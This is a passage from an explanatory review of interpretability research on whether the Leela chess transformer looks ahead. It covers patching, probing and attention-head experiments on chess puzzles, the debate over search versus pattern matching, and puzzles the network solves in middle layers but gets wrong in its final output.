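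The altered boards have no history of their own, so Sandmann and colleagues gave each one the full history of the unaltered puzzle, even though no legal move leads from the last position in that history to the altered board. To check whether this mismatch affected the results, they repeated the patching with the current position in every history slot, and again with the retrained network. The results were qualitatively the same.

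On the solved puzzles, the 3rd move's target square again mattered far more in the middle layers than other squares did, and its influence faded as the information reached the 1st move's target. The probe predicted the 3rd move with up to 90% accuracy, close to the original 92%. The patching comparison is slightly more generous in the replication, which grouped the 3rd move's target with the targets of all later moves in the line and took the largest effect in the group.

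The replication makes it unlikely that the findings come from the retraining or from one particular set of altered boards. But it used the same Leela architecture, training run, weak network and puzzle source as the earlier study, and built on that study's published code, so it does not show whether other chess networks look ahead in the same way.

### What the experiments leave open

Nobody yet knows the full procedure Leela follows. The experiments identify some squares and connections that matter, but not how Leela picks h4 as a promising square or how its layers combine information from the rook heads. The known heads are only part of the mechanism, and other heads that do not specialise in one type of piece may also contribute to look-ahead. Piece-movement heads probably have many simpler uses as well. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) begins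 to examine a chess transformer in finer detail, interpreting individual features and checking the interpretations with statistical tests based on the rules of chess.

There is also disagreement about how general the mechanism is. The commenter who suggested that Leela recognises multi-move patterns argued that these methods could not distinguish such patterns from look-ahead, even in principle. Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a spectrum. For example, a network might learn that a bishop can block a rook's mate only on h4, anywhere on that file, or in any position with a rook mate. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and argued that the attention heads suggest mechanisms shared across many different positions.

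The commenter proposed a thought experiment to distinguish looking ahead from relying on patterns. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but the checkmate training data would leave out one tactical motif. A network that looks ahead could follow its own preferred moves to the final position and recognise the mate, while one that relies on patterns would never have learned to connect this motif with checkmate. Jenner expected a network to predict the mate if the missing motif was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one. He also thought the result would depend on how much computation the two tasks shared, so a correct prediction might not settle the question.

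Jenner and colleagues define look-ahead in a way that does not require a fully general algorithm, and they present good evidence for it in many of the puzzles they tested. But they tested only one line of play in each puzzle, and they chose the puzzles because look-ahead was likely to matter in them.

More puzzlingly, the team found no sign that the target square of the opponent's reply, the 2nd move, plays a role like that of the 3rd move's target. Anyone calculating the example would have to consider Black's capture on g6. In most of the puzzles, the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, so patching cannot separate their effects. But even when the team looked only at puzzles where the squares differ, the 2nd move's target did not stand out. In L12H12, cutting the connection from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd move's target had even less effect than cutting the connection to the 1st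 move's target.

Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that Leela needs little computation to find it. Alternatively, removing information about the reply may not make the 1st move look worse. Without Black's best reply in the calculation, the knight move looks at least as good as before, so Leela has no reason to abandon it. Leela could then be using the opponent's move without patching revealing it, because the experiment measures only how far the correct move's log-odds fall. Jenner also mentions in the blog post that one attention head seemed to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the team did not investigate it thoroughly enough to include it in the paper.

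## Which chess positions show look-ahead, and which do not

The puzzle filter favoured sacrifices, so Jenner and colleagues' averages mostly describe one kind of tactic. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent responds to the first move by capturing the piece that just moved, compared with 47% in the original Lichess set.

### Puzzles with and without a capture on the first square

Jenner and colleagues repeated each experiment on puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, capturing the piece there, and on puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere. The effects were generally much stronger in the first group. The team suggests that sacrifices may be more important in Leela's processing, or that some of the network parts they identified may specialise in sacrifices.

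Most of the results followed the same pattern in the second group, but the effects were smaller. The exception was head L12H12, whose connection from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's no longer stood out from the rest of the head. Patching the head's whole output also had a much smaller effect in this group.

A rough calculation shows how much the mix of puzzles could change the average effect. Patching the 3rd move's target square lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. If the effect were zero in the second group, it would have to average about 2.27 in the first. A set with the first group's original 47% share would then average about 1.06, which takes a move from 50% to 26% instead of 13%. The real effect in the second group is above zero, so the average effect should fall by less than this, unless the easy puzzles that the filter removed behave differently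 in other ways.

The split is also just an approximate test for sacrifices, because the first two moves also share a target square in an even trade, where one player captures a piece and the other recaptures.

### Sorting puzzles by where the moves land

Cruz sorted the puzzles more finely, labeling each one by where its moves land. The label gives each move a number for its target square. The first square is 1, each new square gets the next number, and a move to a square that an earlier move landed on repeats that square's number.

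In the puzzle from the earlier sections, the knight lands on g6, the pawn takes it on g6 and the rook lands on h4, so the label is 112. If Black's reply landed on e7 instead, the label would be 123, because all three squares would be different. In a 122 puzzle, the opponent moves to a new square and the player then moves there too, normally to capture the piece that just moved. In a 111 puzzle, all three moves land on the same square, as in a series of captures.

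Longer lines follow the same rule. Suppose White gives up a knight on g6 and then a rook on h7, Black takes each in turn, and White's queen then moves to h4. The target squares are g6, g6, h7, h7 and h4, so the label is 11223.

The labels ignore the squares that pieces start from. To check whether this mattered, Cruz divided the puzzles labeled 112 by their starting squares and found no significant difference in the patching results. Each label covers the whole puzzle, so a five-move puzzle labeled 11234 does not count as a 112 puzzle, although Jenner's team would have put it in the same group.

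Cruz reused the earlier team's puzzles for lines of three and five moves. Seven-move puzzles are rarer, so Cruz collected about 2,200 of them under looser rules. The weak network could give the winning first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious to it. Cruz analysed only labels with at least 50 puzzles.

### The same ordering at different distances

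Cruz considers three successive moves, which are the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. Each target square is labeled with a letter, and different letters mean different squares. Cruz patches the target square of the third move, C, and the effect depends on where the reply lands.

| Pattern | Where the reply and next move land | Moves 1-2-3 | Moves 3-4-5 | Moves 5-6-7 | Effect of patching C |
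|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | Reply on the player's square, next move elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | 1123334 | Strong |
| ABC | Reply and next move on two new squares | 123 | 11234 | 1123345 | Moderate |
| ACC | Reply on a new square, next move on the same one | 122 | 11233 | 1123344 | Weak |

The clearest comparison is between the five-move puzzle sets 11223, 11234 and 11233, whose labels differ only for the last two moves. Patching the 5th move's target square has a strong effect in 11223, a moderate effect in 11234 and almost none in 11233. Cruz found the same order among five-move puzzles whose labels begin with 111 and among those whose labels begin with 123.

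For the 7th move, the order only partly holds. ACC is again the weakest pattern, but AAC and ABC are about equal, and all the effects are small. There are also exceptions at the 3rd move, whose target square matters about equally in 12223, 12334 and 11223 puzzles, even though their first three moves follow ACC, ABC and AAC respectively.

The ordering also does not show that the squares cause the difference. A line with the AAC pattern usually contains a sacrifice, and sacrifices may lead to mate more often or leave the opponent fewer sensible replies. Separating these explanations would require puzzles that match in difficulty, outcome and how forced the moves are, but differ in where the moves land.

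### Which heads matter in which lines

Which attention heads matter most depends on the type of line. In the 112 set, patching the output of L12H12 lowers the log-odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 33%. This is the largest effect of any head in any three-move set. L12H12 matters less in the other sets. In the 111 set, L11H10 and L11H13 matter most, and in the 122 and 123 sets no head stands out.

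Cruz also cut individual connections inside the heads to see which squares the heads link. In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 carries information from the 5th move's target square to those of the 1st and 3rd moves. In 11234 puzzles, it also carries information from the 5th move's square to the 1st move's, but more weakly. In three of the seven-move sets, it has a small role in carrying information from the 7th move's square to the 1st move's.

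L12H12 therefore seems to respond more to a pattern of squares than to a fixed distance in time. When a line contains the AAC pattern twice, as 11223 does, the later occurrence often takes precedence. Some puzzle sets don't fit this explanation. In 12334 puzzles, the head should mainly carry information from the 5th move's square, but it mainly carries information from the 3rd. In 12344 puzzles, it appears to do something else entirely.

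Head L12H17 has little effect in three-move puzzles but matters in some longer ones. Leela relies on it more than on L12H12 in 11231 puzzles, where the 5th move goes to the same square as the 1st. Head L13H3 has a smaller effect, mostly in 11223 and 11233 puzzles. All three heads carry information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square.

The role of L11H10 and L11H13 is less clear. Patching their whole output affects Leela's choice in 111 puzzles and some longer ones, but cutting their connections between the squares of the line has little effect. Sandmann and colleagues found a similar division in forgotten puzzles, which Leela solves in an intermediate layer but not in its final output. In these puzzles, L12H17 and L13H3 behaved much like L12H12, but cutting the corresponding connection in L11H10 or L11H13 had no visible effect. The two layer-11 heads may help Leela with exchanges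 on one square without passing information about future moves back to the current one.

The roles of some attention heads also depend on whether a line ends in mate. Cruz divided the 112 puzzles by outcome and found that the connection in L12H12 from the third move's square to the first move's was especially important when the third move gave checkmate. In five-move puzzles, L12H17 instead played a larger role when no mate followed. Even when Leela ranked another move above one that led to mate, L12H12 attended mainly to the squares of the mating line.

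The results support a difference in degree between checkmates and other positions more clearly than they support Cruz's conclusion that Leela has mechanisms specific to checkmate. Cruz excluded checkmates from the puzzles with two good lines, but the attention head L12H12 still linked the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's in those puzzles.

### The 5th and 7th moves

The 5th move provides the best evidence that Leela can use information from beyond the 3rd move. Patching the 5th move's target square has a noticeable effect in most of the five-move sets, and in some of them attention head L12H12 moves information directly from that square to the 1st move's target square. The puzzle filter also ensures that Leela finds the 5th move when play reaches that point.

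Probes give similar results. Cruz trained them to predict the target square of each future move in "12345" puzzles, where no two moves land on the same square. Their accuracy was high for both players' moves and generally highest after layer 13. It fell for more distant moves, except that the probes predicted the opponent's reply on the 4th move less accurately than the player's own 5th move.

Baseline probes on a network with random parameters did notably better on the 1st and 2nd moves than on later ones, so the earlier moves are easier to predict from the board alone. High accuracy on the 2nd move is therefore weaker evidence of look-ahead than the same accuracy on the 5th would be.

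In 1123456 puzzles, the probe's accuracy for the 7th move was low and only slightly better than that of the probe on the random network. Patching the 7th move's target square also had a small effect in most of the seven-move sets, which is why Cruz places Leela's look-ahead limit near the 7th move.

The choice of puzzles may explain part of the decline. Puzzles in the seven-move set had to be ones where Leela gave each of the first three moves a probability of at least 50%, but there was no minimum for the 5th or 7th move. By then, Leela may assign a higher probability to a different continuation, in which case a probe for the annotated 7th move would fail even if Leela were looking seven moves ahead. The opponent's later replies may also be less forced than the first. The evidence for the 5th move is firmer because the rules for those puzzles were stricter.

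Success on long puzzles does not establish how far a network looks ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that BT4, a newer and larger Leela network also playing without search, solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. A mate in five takes nine moves as counted here, two more than the furthest move Cruz found any sign of in the older network.

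BT4 may look further ahead, but it could also solve these puzzles without representing the final position at the start. It may rate a check that drives the king into the open as strong well before it can detect the mate. It also runs again after every reply, when the mate is fewer moves away.

### Is look-ahead absent from the weak sets, or spread out?

In positions where patching has little effect, Leela may not be looking ahead, or the relevant information may be stored in several places. Tests that disturb one square or one attention head at a time can miss information stored that way.

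The 123 puzzles support the second explanation. Patching the 3rd move's target square has a moderate effect in these puzzles, so attention heads must carry information from that square towards the squares of the 1st move. No single head stands out, so several heads probably carry it together. The probes also locate future moves accurately in 12345 puzzles, which start with the same pattern, so the information is present in lines of this kind.

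The 122 puzzles are harder to judge. The 3rd move's square has little effect, no attention head stands out, and L12H12 does not carry information directly from that square. These results are roughly what we would expect if the mechanism were inactive.

But the patch is also harder to interpret here, because the opponent's reply and the player's next move land on the same square, and the patch may disturb information about both. Removing the opponent's best reply could make the first move look better, which would offset the harm from losing the player's capture. Cruz did not test this. If a probe trained on other puzzles failed only on the 122 puzzles, that would be some evidence that the network does not look ahead in them.

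Sandmann and colleagues provide direct evidence that heads can serve as backups for each other. They tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still Leela's first choice after the second-last layer. Cutting the connection in L12H12 from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Cutting the same connection in L13H3 as well raised the share to 44.4%. When they instead cut the strongest other connection in each of the two heads, the share was only 7.5%. They treat their figures as lower bounds, since information may reach the 1st move's square by other routes.

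The same study also estimated how many puzzles involve look-ahead, which averages cannot show. Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present if patching the 3rd move's target square did more damage than 95% of the same patches on random squares. This test found look-ahead in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could patch. In the remaining 14.1%, the network might not look ahead, or its look-ahead might be spread too widely for a patch on one square to detect. Most forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, so the share could be lower among other puzzles.

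Similar redundancy appears in BT4. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* breaks the network's activations into features, components that each respond to something fairly specific on the board. In one position, White can mate with the queen on h7 because a bishop on d3 protects that square. Three similar features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the bishop's influence to h7. Blocking this link in all three lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.75% to 23.35%.

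A stronger intervention, which subtracted twice each feature's contribution, reduced the probability to 0.7%, but this does more than remove the features because it pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The case also concerns a piece's influence on the current board, not a later move. It shows that the network can use information even when local interventions have small effects, but not that this happens in the 122 puzzles.

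### What the variation implies about pattern matching

Cruz could not rule out that Leela's apparent planning is sophisticated pattern matching. The apparent planning depends on the type of line, which gives that view some support. A general procedure for calculating moves should not need a capture on the first square, and there is no obvious reason it would use different heads for mates and other tactics. A network that had learned many separate tactical patterns could easily handle some of them better than others.

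Leela also sometimes fails on short but unfamiliar problems. Cruz composed simple boards where two first moves each led to mate in two, a situation missing from the Lichess puzzles, and Leela sometimes chose neither. These failures are only weak evidence that Leela relies on familiar patterns, because L12H12 still attended mainly, though faintly, to the squares of the two mating lines, and forgotten puzzles show that Leela can find a move without playing it.

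The 5th move's square matters in 11223, 11234 and 11233 puzzles in the same order as the 3rd move's does in 112, 123 and 122. This is evidence against Leela having learned a separate pattern for each tactic, since there would then be no particular reason for the orders to match. L12H12 also links the 5th move's square to the 3rd move's in some lines, much as it links the 3rd to the 1st. Leela seems to reuse part of the same mechanism at different distances.

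Cruz describes this reuse as general pattern matching across time, so the two views differ less than they first appear to. A head that responds to a learned pattern of squares still contributes to look-ahead if it carries information about the future move. Such a mechanism could be general across time and still work much better for sacrifices than for other moves.

### Positions that remain untested

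Nobody has yet tested Leela's look-ahead systematically in quiet positions, where no forcing move decides the game. The existing methods are hard to apply there because they require a known future move to look for, and in a quiet position several continuations may be about equally good. A small change to the board might then alter Leela's choice just by changing which one is slightly better.

The one defensive example comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. The opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to protect the square. A feature in layer 13 marks on h7 that the knight can defend it, and a feature in layer 14 carries this information to the square where the knight will land. The example suggests that look-ahead is not limited to attacks, but it is a single selected position, and the threat of immediate mate makes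 it far from quiet.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) tested quiet moves, but not quiet positions, in Maia-3, another chess transformer, which imitates human players of a chosen rating. Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a given move changed. Litman then calculated the average layer of the computation behind the move, weighting each head by the size of its effect. As the chosen rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved to deeper layers for every type of move tested, including quiet ones.

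The quiet moves came from boards on which a fork was also available, so the positions were still tactical. Depth is also a poor substitute for a test of look-ahead. Litman compared how far the average shifted for a puzzle's solution and for the best other move on the same board. The average shifted further for the solution, by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, so a longer line to mate made no clear difference. For sacrifices, where the evidence of look-ahead in Leela is strongest, the extra shift was indistinguishable from zero.

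The evidence on easy puzzles is also inconclusive. Jenner's team got noisy early results on ordinary puzzles, and these do not show whether look-ahead was inactive or simply not needed.

The experiments also leave out puzzles that Leela gets wrong at every layer. To study those, researchers would first have to work out which line of play Leela was following. The forgotten puzzles include only wrong answers where the correct move was Leela's top choice at some earlier layer.

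Finally, no experiment measures how often Leela relies on look-ahead in ordinary games. Sandmann and colleagues sampled 10,000 positions from games between chess engines to measure which chess concepts each layer favours. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* used random positions from real games to compare the features behind the network's top two moves. Neither study tested whether future moves affected the network's current choice in those positions. Jenner and colleagues argue that measuring look-ahead across all positions would require a better understanding of how Leela combines it with simple heuristics.

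## Whether Leela compares alternative lines of play

Most of the evidence for look-ahead in Leela comes from puzzles with one good line. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence cannot show whether Leela compares that line with others.

Comparing several lines, rather than following only one, matters when more than one first move looks promising. Suppose White can sacrifice a knight to win a rook, or make a queen move that leads to mate. A network that follows only the knight line will find that it wins the rook and play it. Its look-ahead is accurate, but it misses the mate because it never works out where the queen move leads. A network that searches would follow both lines and choose the mate.

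Leela could benefit from examining one line even if it does not examine the alternatives. Some readers of the study doubted that the distinction between examining one line and comparing several matters much, because a network gains nothing from examining a line unless it compares the result with something. But it could compare the result with a safe-looking move whose consequences it has not examined. Leela's training also rewards it for recognising strong lines, whether or not it compares them with alternatives.

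Leela cannot repeat any of its 15 layers, so it would more plausibly follow several lines at once than one after another. A comment under the blog post by Jenner and colleagues argues that this should be possible, since neural networks tend to have spare computing power. Different squares of the board could also hold information about different lines, such as a rook's future move on h4 and a queen's future move on another square.

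The policy head's softmax weighs the moves' scores against each other, so if each first move's score reflected how well its line turned out, choosing the highest score would complete a small search. To establish that Leela compares lines this way, the experiments have to show that it represents follow-ups to at least two first moves in the same forward pass, and that each follow-up affects the score of its own first move.

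Jenner described an informal test of this to Filan. His team set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves started a mating attack. When they intervened on one of the moves, Leela still evaluated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined. A search would behave this way, because a position is worth as much to the player as the best move available in it:

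v = max(v_A, v_B)

Losing one of two winning moves leaves this maximum unchanged. The team never published the test, because they had no easy way to find many such puzzles automatically.

### Two first moves at about even odds

Cruz ran a more systematic version on puzzles where Leela gives each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30%. After either move, Leela had to give at least 70% to a single reply and then at least 70% to a single follow-up. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's solution, and the two first moves and two follow-ups had to have four different target squares. Cruz also left out puzzles whose solution was checkmate. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these criteria.

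The altered boards used for patching had to spoil both lines. Cruz then replaced the activations of one square at a time, as in the earlier experiments. Patching the target square of first move B consistently raised the odds of A, as expected, because the policy head computes B's score partly from that square. Patching the target square of B's follow-up, the third move of that line, often raised the odds of A too, which is more informative. The same happened with A and B reversed.

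The softmax explains how damage to one line can help the other. If s_m is the score of move m, the log-odds of A are

log-odds(A) = s_A − log Σ e^(s_m), summed over all moves m other than A

Suppose A has a probability of 50%, B has 40% and all other moves share 10%. A patch that lowers B's score by 1 raises A to about 67%, a gain of 0.70 in log-odds, without changing A's score. The result is therefore good evidence that Leela uses a follow-up to B while also considering A, but not that any layer compares the two lines, because the competition could take place entirely in the softmax.

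Cruz charts the effects without listing averages, but describes their range as smaller than in puzzles with one good line, where patching the 3rd move's square lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Cruz attributes this largely to Leela splitting its probability between the lines. The split caps how much A can gain, since in the example above even a patch that eliminated B would raise A only to 83%, a log-odds gain of 1.61. But the split would not explain why a follow-up would have a weaker effect on its own first move. Leaving out checkmates may also have contributed to the smaller range, because L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's, matters most when the line ends in mate.

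The results also vary with the type of position, and the effects on the other line were strongest in the groups of puzzles where L12H12 was important. The charts cover four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each, 267 in all. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, the two first moves had noticeably different probabilities, so "about even odds" is a loose description.

Within L12H12, Cruz cut the connections between the squares of the two lines. The head carried information from each follow-up's square to the square of its own first move, but no significant information between the lines. On boards that Cruz composed with two mates in two, however, L12H12 linked each mating move to the first moves of both lines. Cruz suggests that Leela may be evaluating several winning lines together, but these were a few artificial boards, and Leela did not always choose either mate. When Cruz changed one of these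 boards to discourage the rook moves that Leela had preferred, Leela favoured the mating lines and L12H12 attended to their squares much more strongly.

The even odds alone are not evidence that Leela worked out two lines, because a network can learn to divide its probability between moves that merely look plausible. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) explains that the search behind Leela's training keeps returning to every plausible move, so its visit counts are spread over several moves wherever more than one is reasonable. A network trained to match these counts is penalized heavily for putting all its probability on one move. Miłosz and colleagues also found that when the newer Leela network BT4 failed a puzzle, it ranked the correct move second 71% of the time. This ranking doesn't show whether BT4 followed both lines in those puzzles or only imitated the search's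 spread of visits.

### Separate pathways for separate moves

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* tracks what contributes to each candidate move throughout BT4, rather than testing squares chosen in advance. BT4 has 15 layers with 32 attention heads each.

The individual numbers in a network's activations are hard to interpret because each can take part in many unrelated computations. The study therefore trains simpler stand-ins for BT4's feed-forward networks (also called MLPs) and attention modules. The stand-in for a feed-forward network, a transcoder, computes

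z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)  
ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the vector that enters the feed-forward network at one square, and z lists the activations of 16,384 features. Top-K keeps the 30 strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. The second line approximates the feed-forward network's output from those 30. The replacement for attention also has 16,384 features, each of which passes a single number between squares.

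To find the pathway behind a move, the study subtracts each active feature's contribution from BT4's activations and measures how much the move's probability changes. It keeps the most influential features and connects two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one enough. The stand-ins explain more than 60% of the variance in the outputs they replace, but the attention stand-ins are less accurate in the middle layers. The pathways could therefore miss some of the computation in the layers where future squares matter most in the older network.

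The main case study is the position from the previous section where White's queen can give mate on h7. BT4 assigns 35.8% probability to a pawn capture on g7, 28.8% to the mate, and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. One feature, which marks squares that Black's rook defends, is active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, lowered the probability of the mating move to 9.32%.

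The hesitation seems to come from a white pawn on g2 that is irrelevant to the mate. Removing the feature that detects this pawn raised the mating move's probability to 90.6%. Its score rose by 1.49, while the scores of the pawn capture and the other queen capture fell by 3.05 and 4.19. The study interprets this as BT4 giving too much weight to its own defences. The result also shows that a single early feature can raise the scores of some candidate moves and lower those of others. But because this is a mate in one, BT4 could compare these moves without looking beyond the first move.

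In the familiar puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6 and the rook mate on h4, the pathway for the knight move contains a cluster of features on h4 that represent the rook's attack. A feature in layer 14 carries this information back to g6. In a harder position, the pathway for a knight sacrifice includes a later queen check and a plausible reply by Black. These examples suggest that some pathways contain future moves, but they are selected cases.

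The study then uses three metrics to compare the pathways of BT4's two most likely moves across many positions. Path overlap takes the 100 most influential features for each move, V₁ and V₂, and divides the number they share by the number in either set:

O = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

| Positions | Gap between the two probabilities | Average overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Any | 7.05% | About 13 |
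| Confident | At least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | About 3 |
| Undecided | At most 20 percentage points | 8.39% | About 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | Any | 13.7% | About 24 |
| Random features, for comparison | None | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

Path cohesion is how much, on average, removing a feature affects later features in the same pathway, and path coupling is how much, on average, it affects features in the other move's pathway. Cohesion was higher than coupling in every group. In confident positions, cohesion averaged 67.1% and coupling averaged 1.8%. The study concludes that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

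The figures for confident positions may be unreliable because they depend on the pathway of an unlikely second move. If the top two probabilities differ by at least 80 percentage points, the second move has a probability of at most 10%, and the study mainly traces moves above 25% because noise affects them less. The undecided positions are more relevant to search, and their overlap is about five times as high, though still small.

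Separate pathways are also weaker evidence of search than the word "reasoning" suggests. The study finds that nearly all the influence on a move comes from its source and target squares by the last layer, which follows from the design of the policy head. Two moves with different squares would therefore have largely separate pathways even if BT4 evaluated both from the present board alone. The metrics do show that little passes between the pathways, which agrees with Cruz's finding that L12H12 handles each line separately. If these networks compare lines, they seem to do so mostly at the end, when separately computed scores compete. In the DRC, by contrast, competing routes can suppress each other directly.

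### A test on composed chess problems

The commenter who had suggested that Leela recognises multi-move patterns then tested the idea using the value head, which estimates the chance of winning. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, that estimate should be high. If it chooses the move only because such moves are typical in similar positions, the estimate could still be moderate or low.

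The commenter collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. Composers make such problems hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in ordinary games, so a network that depends on familiar patterns should struggle with them. The commenter removed problems with unusual rules and checked the solutions with a chess engine, which left 54,424. In many of these, White is winning anyway and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to do. The commenter therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

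Leela found the first move in just over half of the problems. It solved the longer mates more often than the shorter ones, whereas a person or program that calculates would find the longer ones harder. Leela's estimated chance of winning was around 40% in the mates it solved, regardless of length, and around 30% in those it failed. The estimate also followed the balance of pieces. When White had far fewer pieces, it fell to about zero, even when Leela had chosen the winning move.

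The commenter accepted that a mix of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead could produce these results, but thought the results ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill at solving puzzles or predicting who will win.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move partly by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. His team had tried to avoid such cases by discarding puzzles that the much weaker network could solve. He predicted that the weak network would give the correct move a non-trivial probability in many of the composed problems. He also expected Leela to be less confident in these problems and often get later moves wrong, and he expected patching to have smaller effects. The commenter had considered the same filter, but worried that critics would then accuse them of choosing puzzles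 that such networks are bad at.

### How far each side's evidence reaches

The commenter's argument assumes that a network that looks ahead should find longer mates harder. But a mate in nine takes 17 moves, and Cruz tested only as far as the 7th, where the effects were already small. Leela's success on the longest problems therefore probably comes from something other than looking ahead to the mate, and does not show what it does in shorter lines. The commenter also suspects that short composed problems have more surprising first moves, which would make the longer ones easier to guess. On Lichess puzzles, BT4's accuracy does fall as the mates get longer, though longer puzzles may also give it more moves to get wrong.

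The shorter composed mates are stronger evidence for the commenter's view. A mate in two or three is within the range where Cruz found look-ahead, but Leela's expected chance of winning was no higher for those mates. Leela probably chose many of the first moves without finding the mate.

This inference assumes that the value head reflects the information the policy head has used. Jenner and colleagues found that patching future squares affects both heads in similar ways, which supports the assumption for their puzzles. But the heads can disagree. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, the value head gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. They ran the value head on the positions after each move, while the commenter ran it on the starting position, so their result does not refute the commenter's, but it does show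 that one head's output is an unreliable guide to what the other has computed.

Neither side's evidence supports a claim about Leela's play in general. The composed problems are unlike ordinary games, and Jenner and colleagues chose their puzzles because look-ahead was likely to matter in them. Jenner told the commenter it was quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He also observed informally, in a comment under the team's post, that the mechanisms they found seemed much less common in random positions.

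The remaining disagreement is mostly about what would count as an algorithm. The commenter expects a network that learns to search to reach a turning point, after which it can replace much of its stored knowledge with a general procedure, and doubts that Leela has reached it. Jenner agrees that Leela probably has not, but sees a continuous range from a lookup table to a search without any rules of thumb. The commenter proposed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure should carry over to them better than patterns learned from competitive play. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but mainly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition, so even a clear success might not resolve the disagreement.

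Cruz's two-line puzzles better support a narrower claim, that in some undecided positions Leela uses the follow-ups to two different first moves, as a search would. For this to count as search, each first move's score would also have to reflect how good its line's outcome is. Cruz's patches damage a follow-up but do not make it better or worse by a known amount. A stronger test would alter the board so that one follow-up wins a rook instead of a pawn, then measure whether information from that follow-up's square raises the first move's score accordingly.

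## Positions where the correct move is found and then discarded

Forgotten puzzles are puzzles that Leela solves at an intermediate layer but gets wrong in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues identified them and argue that Leela finds the solution by looking ahead, but that a learned preference for safe play then overrides it.

### Reading a move from every layer

The policy head normally receives only the output of the last of Leela's 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. To find out which move the policy head would rank first given an earlier layer's output, Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens, a technique from language model research that applies a network's output stage to its intermediate activations.

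Leela's design complicates this because each layer adds its results to the vectors it received and then rescales the sum, so the policy head was trained on vectors that had been through every rescaling step. The team therefore ran each position through all 15 layers, but in the layers after the chosen one they zeroed the outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward networks and kept only the rescaling. The policy head then converted the resulting vectors into move probabilities as usual.

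Some other versions of the lens train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements the team wanted to find. This version has no trained parts, but the policy head never received vectors from intermediate layers in training, so an odd preference at an early layer might come from the method rather than from Leela.

As a check, the team measured playing strength in a tournament between the policies of the input stage and all 15 layers, with 400 games for each pair. They also ran the policies as bots on Lichess. The ratings below use the Elo scale, the usual one for chess players.

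| Policy read after | Tournament rating | Lichess rating, rapid games |
|---|---|---|
| Input stage | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes from there to layer 10, and then climbs steeply. The last three layers add 1,151 points in the tournament, more than all the earlier layers combined. Puzzle solving follows a similar pattern. On harder puzzles, it improves up to 24.8 times as fast per layer after layer 10 as between layers 5 and 10.

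On positions from engine games, the ranking of moves changes between the middle and final layers, but the probabilities stay about as spread out. Until about layer 12, an intermediate layer's ranking has almost no correlation with the final ranking.

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6 and the rook mate on h4, the top move at layer 0 is a queen check, at 40.0%. A rook move that attacks Black's queen then takes the lead, peaks at 69.4% at layer 4 and stays first through layer 8. The knight sacrifice moves into first place at layer 9 with only 14.7%. It rises to 35.3% at layer 11 and 53.1% at layer 12, around the depth where the earlier patching experiments found information moving from h4 to g6. It drops to 33.2% at layer 13 while a quiet pawn move gains ground, but it recovers and finishes at 70.7%, so Leela solves the puzzle.

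### What the forgotten puzzles have in common

The team collected forgotten puzzles with the same kind of filter that Jenner and colleagues used to collect solved ones. Leela also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once play reached them, suggesting that it could find the rest of the line. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. The team also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes, but examined their causes only in this network.

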